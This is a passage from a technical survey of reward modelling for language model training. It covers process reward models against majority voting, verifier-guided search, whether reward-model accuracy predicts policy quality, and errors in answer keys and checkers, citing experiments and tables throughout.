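*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared sampled labels with human ones on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first error. The noise rate of the sampled labels was 56% when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the continuations and 52% when the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B did. Labels that placed the error too early were mostly on questions the sampling model rarely solved. For Qwen, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on questions the model usually solved, because it could recover from the mistake.

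A larger sampling model doesn't remove the problem. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), sampled labels agreed with human labels on 61% to 67% of steps across seven sampling models. Errors in the human labels, which came from PRM800K, may account for some of the disagreement.

### Process reward models against the vote

Zhang et al. and Ding et al. both compared process reward models with majority voting over eight solutions. The table shows average accuracies. The "Qwen solver" is Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and the "Llama solver" is the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

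| How the answer is chosen | Zhang and colleagues, Qwen solver, 7 benchmarks | Ding and colleagues, Qwen solver, 4 benchmarks | Ding and colleagues, Llama solver, 4 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.2% | 68.7% | 53.2% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B (sampled labels) | 64.2% | 68.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen 7B scorer trained on Math-Shepherd (sampled labels) | 64.3% | 68.3% | – |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 (labels for whole solutions only) | 62.0% | 69.2% | 57.4% |
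| Skywork-PRM-7B | 64.8% | 69.3% | 57.5% |
| Qwen 7B scorer trained on PRM800K (human labels) | 64.9% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (filtered labels) | 67.6% | 70.1% | 55.4% |
| SCAN-Pro, 7B (denoised labels) | – | 70.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (filtered labels) | 69.3% | – | – |
| Perfect selector | 74.7% | 75.7% | 65.0% |

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, every scorer with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse than majority voting except their own Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Both 72-billion-parameter scorers did better than voting, including one that scores only whole solutions. Scorers did better in Ding and colleagues' tests, where most narrowly beat voting with the Qwen solver and most beat it by two to four points with the Llama solver.

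The benchmarks explain part of the difference. On the four that both groups used, Skywork and the vote tied at 69.0% in Zhang and colleagues' results, and the scorer trained on human labels reached 68.9%. The scorers' losses to the vote came mainly from the other three benchmarks. On MMLU STEM, a multiple-choice test that includes science, Skywork scored 67.7% and the vote 73.8%. Voting does not depend on whether a scorer's training carries over to a new subject.

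The groups also scored whole solutions differently. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, while Ding and colleagues took the lowest. Multiplying tends to give longer solutions lower scores. For example, if every step scores 0.98, a solution with 10 steps gets 0.82 and one with 30 gets 0.55. This may have lowered EurusPRM-Stage2's results, since it averaged 66.1% on the four shared benchmarks with multiplication and 69.2% with the lowest step score.

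Multiplication makes even less sense for scorers trained on sampled labels. Suppose the values after the steps of a correct solution are 0.8, 0.9 and 1, so their product is 0.72. Adding an opening line that restates the question and has a value of 0.4 cuts the product to 0.29. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for these scorers, while the product or the minimum worked better for scorers trained on human or model-written judgements.

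How much a scorer can gain over the vote also depends on the solver's strength. A perfect selector would beat the vote by 7.0 points with the Qwen solver and by 11.8 with the weaker Llama solver. Xie and colleagues' tests with the stronger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fit this pattern. The vote scored 75.8%, and only Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (76.1%) and Xie and colleagues' own scorer (75.9%) did slightly better. Six scorers from other developers got between 71.9% and 75.0%.

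A scorer's skill at finding errors is a poor guide to these results. ProcessBench measures that skill with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has an F1 of 73.5 and EurusPRM-Stage2 only 31.3, yet EurusPRM-Stage2 was two points better at choosing among the Llama solver's answers. One reason is that best-of-N counts only the final answer, so a scorer's result doesn't improve when it correctly rejects a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that four of the scorers gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions, which suggests that their scores depend mainly on the answer.

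### Search that discards the right path

A scorer can also guide a solution while the language model writes it. In step-level beam search, the model writes K partial solutions, the scorer selects the best b, and the model extends each of these in K/b ways. This repeats until b solutions are complete.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifier-guided search with independent sampling, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one completed solution is right. Coverage is an upper limit on how often a system could pick out a right solution, but it doesn't measure the system's ability to do so.

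On GSM8K, search guided by a process reward model beat independent sampling by more than 20 points when each method completed one solution. It fell behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On the harder MATH problems, independent sampling overtook search guided by a value model at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

The next table gives search's lead in coverage for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. In the last row, neither the language model nor the scorer had trained on problems from the hardest level.

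| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The comparison overstates search's initial lead because it counts only completed solutions. Search generated eight candidates for every path it kept, so it produced far more text than independent sampling did.

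Value-guided search falls behind because the scorer discards every path that could still succeed. Yu and colleagues identified such paths by sampling continuations, and attributed 77% to 89% of the failed searches to bad selection. In the rest, the model had failed to write a usable step. The scorer's mistakes affect all the surviving paths, so 32 completed solutions can share one early error, whereas errors in independent samples occur separately.

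Yu and colleagues found that relying less on the scorer helped: when they chose paths at random, favoring those with higher scores, a usable path survived more often in every setting. When the choice was nearly uniform, survival improved by 1.6 points on GSM8K and 11.2 points on unfamiliar MATH problems. They measured this at individual selection stages, so the results don't show how much final coverage would improve.

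### Cleaner labels and judges that reason

Zhang and colleagues' own scorer did well partly because they filtered its training data. They had a 72-billion-parameter language model check each solution, and kept a solution only if the model's judgement and the sampled labels agreed on where the first error was. In a trial with 860,000 solutions, the filter kept about 40%. A scorer trained on these was about as good at finding errors as one trained on the language model's judgements of the full set, and much better than one trained on all the sampled labels.

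SCAN produces its labels without a larger model. Ding and colleagues discard questions that the sampling model rarely solves, since its failures on them reveal little about any step. They then divide a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole question and cap the result at 1. In the multiples-of-3 problem, the overall rate is 0.4, so "There are six multiples" gets min(0.8/0.4, 1) = 1, and "There are seven" gets 0.05/0.4 = 0.125. They use these soft labels only for the steps just before the detected error, where sampled labels are most often wrong.

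Denoising reduced the noise rate from 56% to 19% with the Llama model and from 52% to 29% with the Qwen model. With the Qwen solver, SCAN-Pro matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's 70.1% after training on 197,000 examples instead of 1.5 million. It was worse at locating errors, with an F1 of 59.1. Solutions with correct final answers are also accepted for its training without checking their steps, so some flawed reasoning is still labelled as correct.

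Xie and colleagues address self-correction by having a language model discount any successful continuation that explicitly corrects the step under test. During training, they also replace a label with the scorer's own prediction when the two differ strongly. These two changes raised the scorer's F1 from 30.4 to 57.4 and its best-of-8 accuracy from 71.5% to 75.9%, which only brought it level with the majority vote's 75.8%.

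A scorer can also reason before it gives a verdict. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to write an analysis of each step and then judge it. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge when its verdict matches a label derived from sampled continuations. In some versions, the label depends on whether the step raises or lowers the chance of success. The usual rule, which labels a step as good if any sampled continuation succeeds, would give the same label to a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% and one that lowers it from 60% to 55%.

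Xiong and colleagues report that the judge finds errors more accurately than scorers trained as ordinary classifiers, and that it improves both search and the selection of training data. But its labels still come from sampling, so reasoning cannot remove consistent errors in those labels.

### Weighting the votes

A system can combine the scorer and the vote in a weighted vote, where each final answer receives the sum of the scores of the solutions that reach it. On the harder question, if right solutions score 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.4, the right answer's share is 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the common mistake's is 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the right answer wins. In the first example, if scores cannot exceed 1, the nonsense's share is at most 0.01, far too little to win.

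Weighted voting works only if the scores have a meaningful zero. Scores from a reward model trained only on comparisons don't have one, and adding 100 to all of them would make the weighted vote nearly the same as a plain majority vote. Scorers that output a probability of success avoid this problem, as does Majority-of-the-Bests, which uses only the order of the scores.

Weighting may add little when the scorer is good and the solver is strong. Ding and colleagues found that weighting raised SCAN-Pro's result from 70.1% to 70.2%.

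Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) got larger gains on competition problems with STEP, described in *Hidden States as Early Signals*. Its scorer is a tiny network that takes as input the language model's internal state at the end of each reasoning step. They trained it on 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong solutions, labelling every step by whether the final answer was right. A solution's weight is the average of its step scores. The next table compares three ways of counting the same 64 solutions per problem. The middle column uses weights from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

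| Language model and test | Plain vote | Weighted by process reward model | Weighted by STEP scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 65.0% | 67.5% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 70.0% | 71.7% | 75.8% |

Each test has only 30 problems, so the gains over the plain vote, averaged over four runs, are one problem or less on AIME and about two on HMMT. But the direction is consistent, and the STEP scorer also came first on graduate-level science questions, beating the plain vote by 1.1 and 1.4 points. Liang and colleagues trained a separate scorer for each language model on that model's own solutions, which may be why STEP did better than a much larger general-purpose scorer.

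The scores also save time because they are available before a solution is finished. The full STEP method drops the lowest-scoring solution whenever the GPU's memory fills up. On AIME with the 8-billion-parameter model, this cut the time per problem from 2,259 seconds to 891, and accuracy was still 85.0%.

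## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Developers can download a reward model instead of training one, and public benchmarks rank these models by accuracy. More accurate reward models tend to train better policies, but accuracy is not a reliable predictor of policy quality. It is least reliable for policy gradient methods, which depend on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order.

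### Why benchmarks use ranking accuracy

Some benchmark examples have one preferred answer and several rejected ones. For these, ranking accuracy is the share of examples in which the reward model scores the preferred answer above every rejected one. Random guessing therefore gives an accuracy of 50% with one rejected answer and 25% with three.

Measuring a reward model's accuracy requires only labels for which answer is better, not how much better. Accuracy can be compared directly across reward models with different scales and zero points. Scoring a few thousand answers also takes far less compute than training a policy with every candidate reward model.

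A benchmark's answers usually come from a mixture of language models, whereas training applies the reward model to the policy's own answers. A reward model's accuracy on the policy's own answers (on-policy accuracy) can differ a lot from its accuracy on other answers (off-policy accuracy).

### Two early experiments

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested the link in 2024 with ten reward models, all built from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers flipped a different share of the training labels for each one. Every model then took a turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They measured success as

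(gold reward gained by training on the proxy) / (gold reward gained by training on the gold model).

A proxy reward model can be scored by dividing the increase in gold reward from training on the proxy by the increase from training on the gold model itself. If the increases are 1.2 and 2 points, the ratio is 0.6. The rank correlation between this ratio and accuracy on RewardBench, a popular benchmark, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

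The reward models in this design differ only in their wrong labels, which reduce accuracy but also pull scores together. If labellers prefer one answer 99% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts the two scores 4.6 points apart. After a random fifth of the labels are flipped, the preference rate is 79% and the gap is 1.35. Accuracy and spread fall together, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. The 90 pairs also come from only ten reward models, so they are far from independent.

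The choice of test comparisons also mattered. Accuracy best predicted the results of PPO when the preferred answers ranked near the top and the rejected ones in the middle. For best-of-N, comparisons between middling and poor answers worked better. The paper suggests that PPO depends more on how the reward model orders good answers because it moves the policy further. Using more answers per prompt also improved the predictions, even with a fixed labelling budget.

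In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies. They used PPO to train three sizes of the language model T5 to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and the researchers varied the accuracy of these models by stopping their training at different points. The result held for all three qualities.

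There are good reasons to doubt that moderate accuracy was the cause. The models that judged the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models tested. Training length also varied with accuracy, so a later checkpoint could differ in the spread of its scores or in how much it had overfitted. And if twenty checkpoints trained policies equally well and the results differed only by noise, the most accurate checkpoint would produce the best policy only one time in twenty. Finding the best result at moderate accuracy is therefore weak evidence of a paradox.

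Chen and colleagues also found that, on relevance, the reward model that trained the best language model gave higher and more variable rewards than the most accurate reward model. On factuality, however, its rewards varied less. Their results do not reveal a property shared by the reward models that train better language models.

### Same ranking, different spread

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, supplied a mechanism. Suppose the policy writes two kinds of solution, right ones with probability p and wrong ones with probability 1 − p, and the reward model scores them g points apart. If z is the parameter that controls the log-odds of a right solution, then

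slope of the expected score with respect to z = p(1 − p)g

reward variance = p(1 − p)g².

In the multiples-of-3 problem, p is 0.4, so the slope is 0.24 when the gap is 1 and 0.0024 when the gap is 0.01. The reward model still ranks every pair correctly with the smaller gap, but the policy barely changes because the policy gradient follows this slope.

Multiplying all the scores by 100 would seem to solve this. But two reward models can use the same overall range and still differ in how well they separate the answers the policy actually writes:

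| Kind of solution | Share of the policy's answers | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and clear | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Right but muddled | 30% | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Wrong | 50% | −0.90 | 0.96 |
| Gibberish | almost never | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Both models rank everything correctly, but for this policy model A has a reward variance of 0.64 and model B has a reward variance of 0.00024. B's variance is low because it uses nearly all of its range to separate sensible text from gibberish, which this policy rarely writes. A policy that often wrote gibberish would learn quickly from B. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy.

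A small slope at the start could in principle grow quickly. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't, because low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least

constant × (average reward variance)^(−1/3).

This holds for the true reward as well as the proxy. The constant depends on the desired gain, the KL penalty, the answer length and the network. Model B's variance is about 2,600 times smaller than A's, so its minimum training time is about 14 times longer. Actual training can take longer than this minimum. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every answer, the exponent is −1/2 and the factor is 51 instead of 14.

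For that simplified policy, they also prove that a reward model that gets most comparisons wrong can still lead to fast training. For example, with 1,000 possible answers, a reward model might put an excellent one far above the rest but order the other 999 backwards. It would be right only on comparisons that involve the excellent answer, about 0.2% of the total. Training would still raise the probability of that answer, in a time at most proportional to 1 divided by its starting probability. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model, by contrast, can take arbitrarily long.

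The theory assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Training in practice estimates the gradient from samples, and when the gradient is small, the sampling noise can be larger than the gradient itself. Multiplying the reward model's scores to enlarge the gradient also enlarges the noise. Razin and colleagues saw the same trends when they rescaled the scores in preliminary experiments.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group, so it rescales each prompt separately. In the example, this turns A's three scores into about 1.4, 0.7 and −1.0, and B's into about 1.7, 0.4 and −0.9, which removes most of B's disadvantage. However, an error of 0.03 would do little harm in A but would reverse B's ranking of neighbouring kinds of solution, and GRPO would magnify that error along with the useful differences.

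### The Pythia experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B using RLOO. A public reward model called ArmoRM served as the true reward. They trained five proxies on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by shrinking ArmoRM's scores a thousandfold on half the prompts. This proxy still ranked the answers to each prompt perfectly, but on half the prompts it gave different answers nearly equal scores.

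| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy training data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (true reward) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers scaled each model's scores to a total variance of 1 over all prompts and answers. A reward variance of 0.630 therefore means that about 63% of the variation is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, and a baseline removes it.

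Training on the accurate but flat model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate proxies. In the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy even beat training on the true reward, but that advantage didn't last. With the weaker proxies, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as in the overoptimisation experiments. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

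Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The next table compares these correlations with those from four repeats on a smaller policy, Pythia-1B.

| Set-up | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy combined |
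|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | −0.51 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different score scaling | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | −0.51 | 0.29 |

With only six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Variance alone barely exceeds that threshold in only one of the five set-ups. The combined measure is more consistent, but it fails in the last row, where all the reward models except the flat one had similar variances.

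Across the five ordinary proxies in the Pythia-2.8B experiment, variance and on-policy accuracy have a correlation of 0.999, so their effects can't be separated. Only the artificial sixth model, which has perfect accuracy and little variance, breaks this pattern, and it accounts for the negative correlation with on-policy accuracy. The experiment shows that a reward model with little variance can train a language model poorly, but not how often low variance is the problem among reward models used in practice.

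### The best teacher depends on the policy

A second set of experiments used four public reward models. The table shows the gain in true reward for six policies, again measured with ArmoRM. The first row gives each reward model's RewardBench score. "Fine-tuned" policies had learned from example answers to prompts like those used in training, and "Instruct" policies are the developer's chat versions.

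| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
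| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

No reward model was best for every policy, as the theory predicts. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and training against it raised the proxy reward most, but because its accuracy was low, little of that increase carried over to the true reward.

Benchmark scores predicted gains better in these results than in the Pythia experiment. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the largest gain for four of the six policies, although its lead on the last of those four is within the noise. The reward model with the lowest score produced the smallest gain for the four fine-tuned policies. But when GRPO replaced RLOO, the top scorer produced the smallest gain for Pythia-1B, 0.067 compared with 0.131 for the best reward model.

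### Errors that do harm and errors that help

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sorted errors by what they do to training. In their simplest setting, where answers share no features, the parameter that controls an answer's log-probability (its logit) grows at the rate

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score).

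A wrong score is therefore mostly harmless if it stays below the average, because training makes the answer less likely anyway. It does harm if the answer is excellent, because the policy then fails to learn it. An error is also harmless if the policy rarely writes the answer.

For the proof to hold, "hardly ever" must mean a probability that shrinks exponentially with training time. With feature vectors of length 1 and an error of 2 points, the probability must be below about 1 in 2 million to guarantee that two policies stay within 1% of each other for one unit of training time. For two units, it must be below about 1 in 50 billion. This requirement is probably far stricter than necessary, but the guarantee doesn't cover nonsense that appears once in a thousand answers.

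A reward model can harm training by scoring a bad answer above the best one. Shang and colleagues identify a less obvious harmful error, in which the reward model gives a bad answer a middling score. The policy may then settle on that answer and take a long time to shift to a better one, even though the reward model still ranks the best answer first.

The same problem exists when the scores are correct. In one of their simulations, the policy starts with a 5% chance of writing the best answer, a 50% chance of writing a mediocre one and a 15% chance of writing each of three bad ones. The table compares how fast each logit grows at the start under the true reward and under a proxy that wrongly marks the mediocre answer as bad.

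| Answer | Probability | True reward | Growth | Proxy reward | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Each bad one | 15% | −1 | −0.15 | −1 | −0.015 |

With the true reward, the mediocre answer's logit grows eight times as fast as the best answer's because the policy writes it ten times as often. The best answer's probability falls at first. If the policy reaches 99% mediocre answers and 1% best answers, the average reward is 0.802 and the best answer's logit grows at a rate of only 0.002. With the proxy, the policy moves directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues call this kind of error in the proxy beneficial.

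They prove that the time lost in the trap grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability, p, approaches zero. Their guaranteed slowdown relative to the proxy is more modest. The time needed is at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most proportional to 1/p with the proxy. Making the best answer a thousand times rarer multiplies the first bound by about 1,700 and the second by 1,000.

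Reward variance at the start of training doesn't predict whether the policy will get stuck. In the example, the initial variance is 0.82 with the true reward and 0.19 with the proxy, yet the policy learns more slowly with the true reward. The true reward's variance collapses later, once the policy writes almost nothing but the mediocre answer.

Similarity between answers can change how well the language model trains. If a mediocre answer shares features with the best one, learning it also helps the model produce the best one, so giving the mediocre answer a low score may do harm. For example, a half-finished proof may lead the model towards a complete one, while a fluent evasion may lead it away from a real answer. A ranking of the answers doesn't show these similarities.

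### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues turned this into a measure that forgives errors unlikely to do damage. Harm-aware accuracy counts an example as correct if

highest rejected score < the larger of (preferred answer's score, policy's average score).

Suppose the policy's answers to a prompt score 0.5 on average. If the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4, ordinary accuracy counts this as an error, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because training would push both answers down. If the preferred answer scores 0.6 and the rejected one 0.7, both measures count an error. Estimating the average requires a few sampled answers per prompt (the researchers used ten), which takes little compute compared with a training run.

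The test used 13 public reward models to train each of four language models with RLOO, three times per combination. ArmoRM again served as the true reward. The next table shows the rank correlations calculated from the published scores, and the share of the best possible gain that a developer would lose by choosing the most accurate reward model.

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy: correlation | Harm-aware: correlation | Ordinary accuracy: gain lost | Harm-aware: gain lost |
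|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | just under 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The harm-aware version was clearly better for the two Llama models and made little or no difference to the correlations for the others. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had not been trained to follow instructions, and its average score was probably so low that hardly any rejected answer fell below it, which would leave few errors to discount. Weighting each example by how likely the policy was to write its answers didn't help consistently.

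Neither measure predicted the worst failure. The reward model internlm2-1_8b-reward had an ordinary accuracy of 82.8%, about the middle of the group, and an unremarkable harm-aware accuracy of 85.0% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. After Llama was trained with it, however, its answers beat those of the untrained version only 0.9% of the time, according to a GPT judge. The same reward model was the best of the 13 for OLMo.

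The correlations also depend heavily on which learned model stands in for the true reward, so accuracy can look like a good predictor in one experiment and a bad one in another. With a Skywork reward model instead of ArmoRM as the judge of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.76 for ordinary accuracy and 0.89 for the harm-aware version. However, the top five of the 13 reward models in that test all belonged to the judge's own Skywork series, and they may share its errors as well as its strengths.

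### Should partly correct answers earn partial credit?

A policy can also get stuck on mediocre answers when a program assigns the reward. If a task has two requirements, a developer can award half a point for each or award a point only when the answer meets both. Partial credit gives the policy more feedback, but it also gives it an incentive to produce answers that meet only one requirement.

Suppose 58% of the policy's answers meet only the easy requirement (partly correct), 2% meet both (fully correct) and 40% meet neither. If partly correct answers get half credit, the average reward is 0.31. The growth formula then gives 0.58 × 0.19 = 0.11 for partly correct answers and 0.02 × 0.69 = 0.014 for fully correct ones. If only fully correct answers earn a reward, the average is 0.02, and the formula gives −0.012 for partly correct answers and 0.020 for fully correct ones.

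Shang and colleagues tested both schemes by adding pairs of formatting rules to ordinary prompts and training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. In one pair, the response had to start with a verb, and each word had to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. At the start of training, the policy met the first rule far more often than the second. It learned only the first rule with partial credit, but could learn both with all-or-nothing rewards. In another pair, the response had to include exactly 13 numbers and put each word on a new line. The policy initially met these two rules at similar rates, and both schemes worked.

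Training with all-or-nothing rewards can also fail. On the first pair of rules, it succeeded in only about half the runs, and in the rest the policy learned neither rule. GRPO has nothing to learn from when no answer in a group fully succeeds. With 96 answers per prompt, as in this experiment, that happens 38% of the time if the policy's success rate is 1%, and 91% of the time if it is 0.1%.

Unequal starting rates don't always cause problems. For some other pairs of rules, the policy learned both at a similar pace with partial credit, even though one was much easier at the start. All-or-nothing rewards sometimes failed completely on these pairs. Shang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which starting with partial credit and switching to all-or-nothing rewards later worked better than using all-or-nothing rewards throughout, when full success was very rare. The sensible choice depends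 on whether the starting policy ever gets everything right, which developers can check by sampling.

### The case for benchmarks

Most of these experiments used learned judges in place of the true reward. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human voters instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the benchmark Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They trained versions of one language model with different reward models and put the resulting models on a public site where people compare anonymous answers. They then checked which benchmark measures had predicted the votes. Accuracy on human preference comparisons was a good predictor.

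The training method may explain part of that success. The reward models picked better and worse answers from a fixed set of samples, and the policy learned from the resulting pairs by direct preference optimization. This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so small differences between them are not a disadvantage. PPE's result is good evidence that accuracy matters to real users when training depends on rankings, but weaker evidence about PPO or GRPO.

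RewardBench 2, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses harder questions and typically requires the reward model to pick the one good answer out of four. Its scores predict best-of-N results well, but they predict the results of reinforcement learning only when the reward model and the policy descend from the same base model. The top-ranked reward model may therefore give worse results than its rank suggests when used to train a policy from a different base model.

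The experiments of Shang and colleagues suggest that sharing a model family with the policy isn't enough to make a reward model good for training it. The reward model with the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 13, at 84.1, was built on Llama 3.1, yet it ranked 12th and 11th for training the two Llama 3.2 policies, 12th for OLMo and 10th for Qwen. Since ArmoRM was the judge, some of this could reflect how ArmoRM scores responses, but a GPT judge also placed the reward model near the bottom for three of the four policies.

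Part of the problem was that the prompts differed. Accuracy predicted the results much worse when the researchers measured it on RewardBench 2's questions instead of the training prompts, with ArmoRM supplying the labels both times. Choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy on the benchmark's questions would have missed out on between 6% and 28% of the best possible gain. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* also found that the link between accuracy and PPO results weakened as the researchers reworded more of the test prompts.

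### Why best-of-N needs only the order

Best-of-N uses a reward model's scores only to rank answers. If the model ranks every pair correctly, the answer it scores highest among N is always the best one. Razin and colleagues include a proof of this to show that the value of accuracy depends on the method. Models A and B from the earlier example would always pick equally good answers. The proof applies only to perfectly accurate reward models, and the scorer that failed with 256 samples was 98% accurate.

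Without a KL penalty, policy gradient training on either A or B eventually leads to the best answer, because perfect accuracy guarantees that this answer has the highest score, but training on B takes far longer. With a KL penalty, the best policy also depends on how far apart the scores are, so A and B lead to different policies. With a penalty weight of 0.05, as in the Pythia experiment, training on A would make nearly all solutions right and clear, while training on B would raise the share of such solutions from 20% to only 32%, however long it ran.

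### What to measure before choosing a reward model

The most direct way to compare reward models for best-of-N is to sample N answers per prompt from the actual policy, take the one each candidate reward model scores highest, and have people or an exact checker judge the selected answers. N should match the number planned for use.

Reinforcement learning requires more checks, but several of them can use the same set of samples. Razin and colleagues used 500 training prompts with ten answers each. Labels on some of those answers give the on-policy accuracy, and comparisons between good and mediocre answers deserve extra weight. Even without labels, the reward model's scores show how much of their variation is between answers to the same prompt. A very low share suggests that training may be slow, especially with a KL penalty or without GRPO's rescaling. A high share isn't enough reason to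 choose a reward model, as the results for RM-Gemma-2B showed.

It also helps to read the answers that the policy writes often and that score a little above its average, because training will reinforce these first. If they are evasive or half finished, the policy may get stuck on them even though the reward model ranks better answers higher.

None of these figures predicts the outcome reliably enough to replace a trial. A developer with two or three promising candidates should do a small policy training run with each and judge each resulting policy by something other than the reward model that trained it. The runs have to be long enough for a decline in the policy to appear, since the proxies that improved the Pythia policy fastest were also the first to stop helping. A new starting policy needs a new trial, because the reward model that was best for OLMo ruined a Llama model of about the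 same size.

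## Training on wrong answer keys and faulty checkers

In maths and programming, a verifier can often replace a learned reward model, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The verifier compares each final answer with a stored reference answer, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

These rewards contain errors too. The reference answer may be wrong, as it would be if the key to the multiples-of-3 problem gave 60 instead of 63. The verifier may also misjudge an answer, for example by rejecting 0.5 because the key has 1/2, or by accepting a program whose bug the tests miss. Random verifier errors mostly slow training down, while wrong reference answers are persistent errors and do more lasting damage.

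*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Rule-based maths checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of right ones. Language models used as verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

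### How random errors shrink the signal

Suppose the verifier accepts right answers at a true-positive rate TPR and wrong answers at a false-positive rate FPR, with independent errors. If the policy solves the question with probability p, the average reward is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Subtracting this as a baseline leaves average advantages of

right answer: (1 − p)(TPR − FPR)

wrong answer: −p(TPR − FPR).

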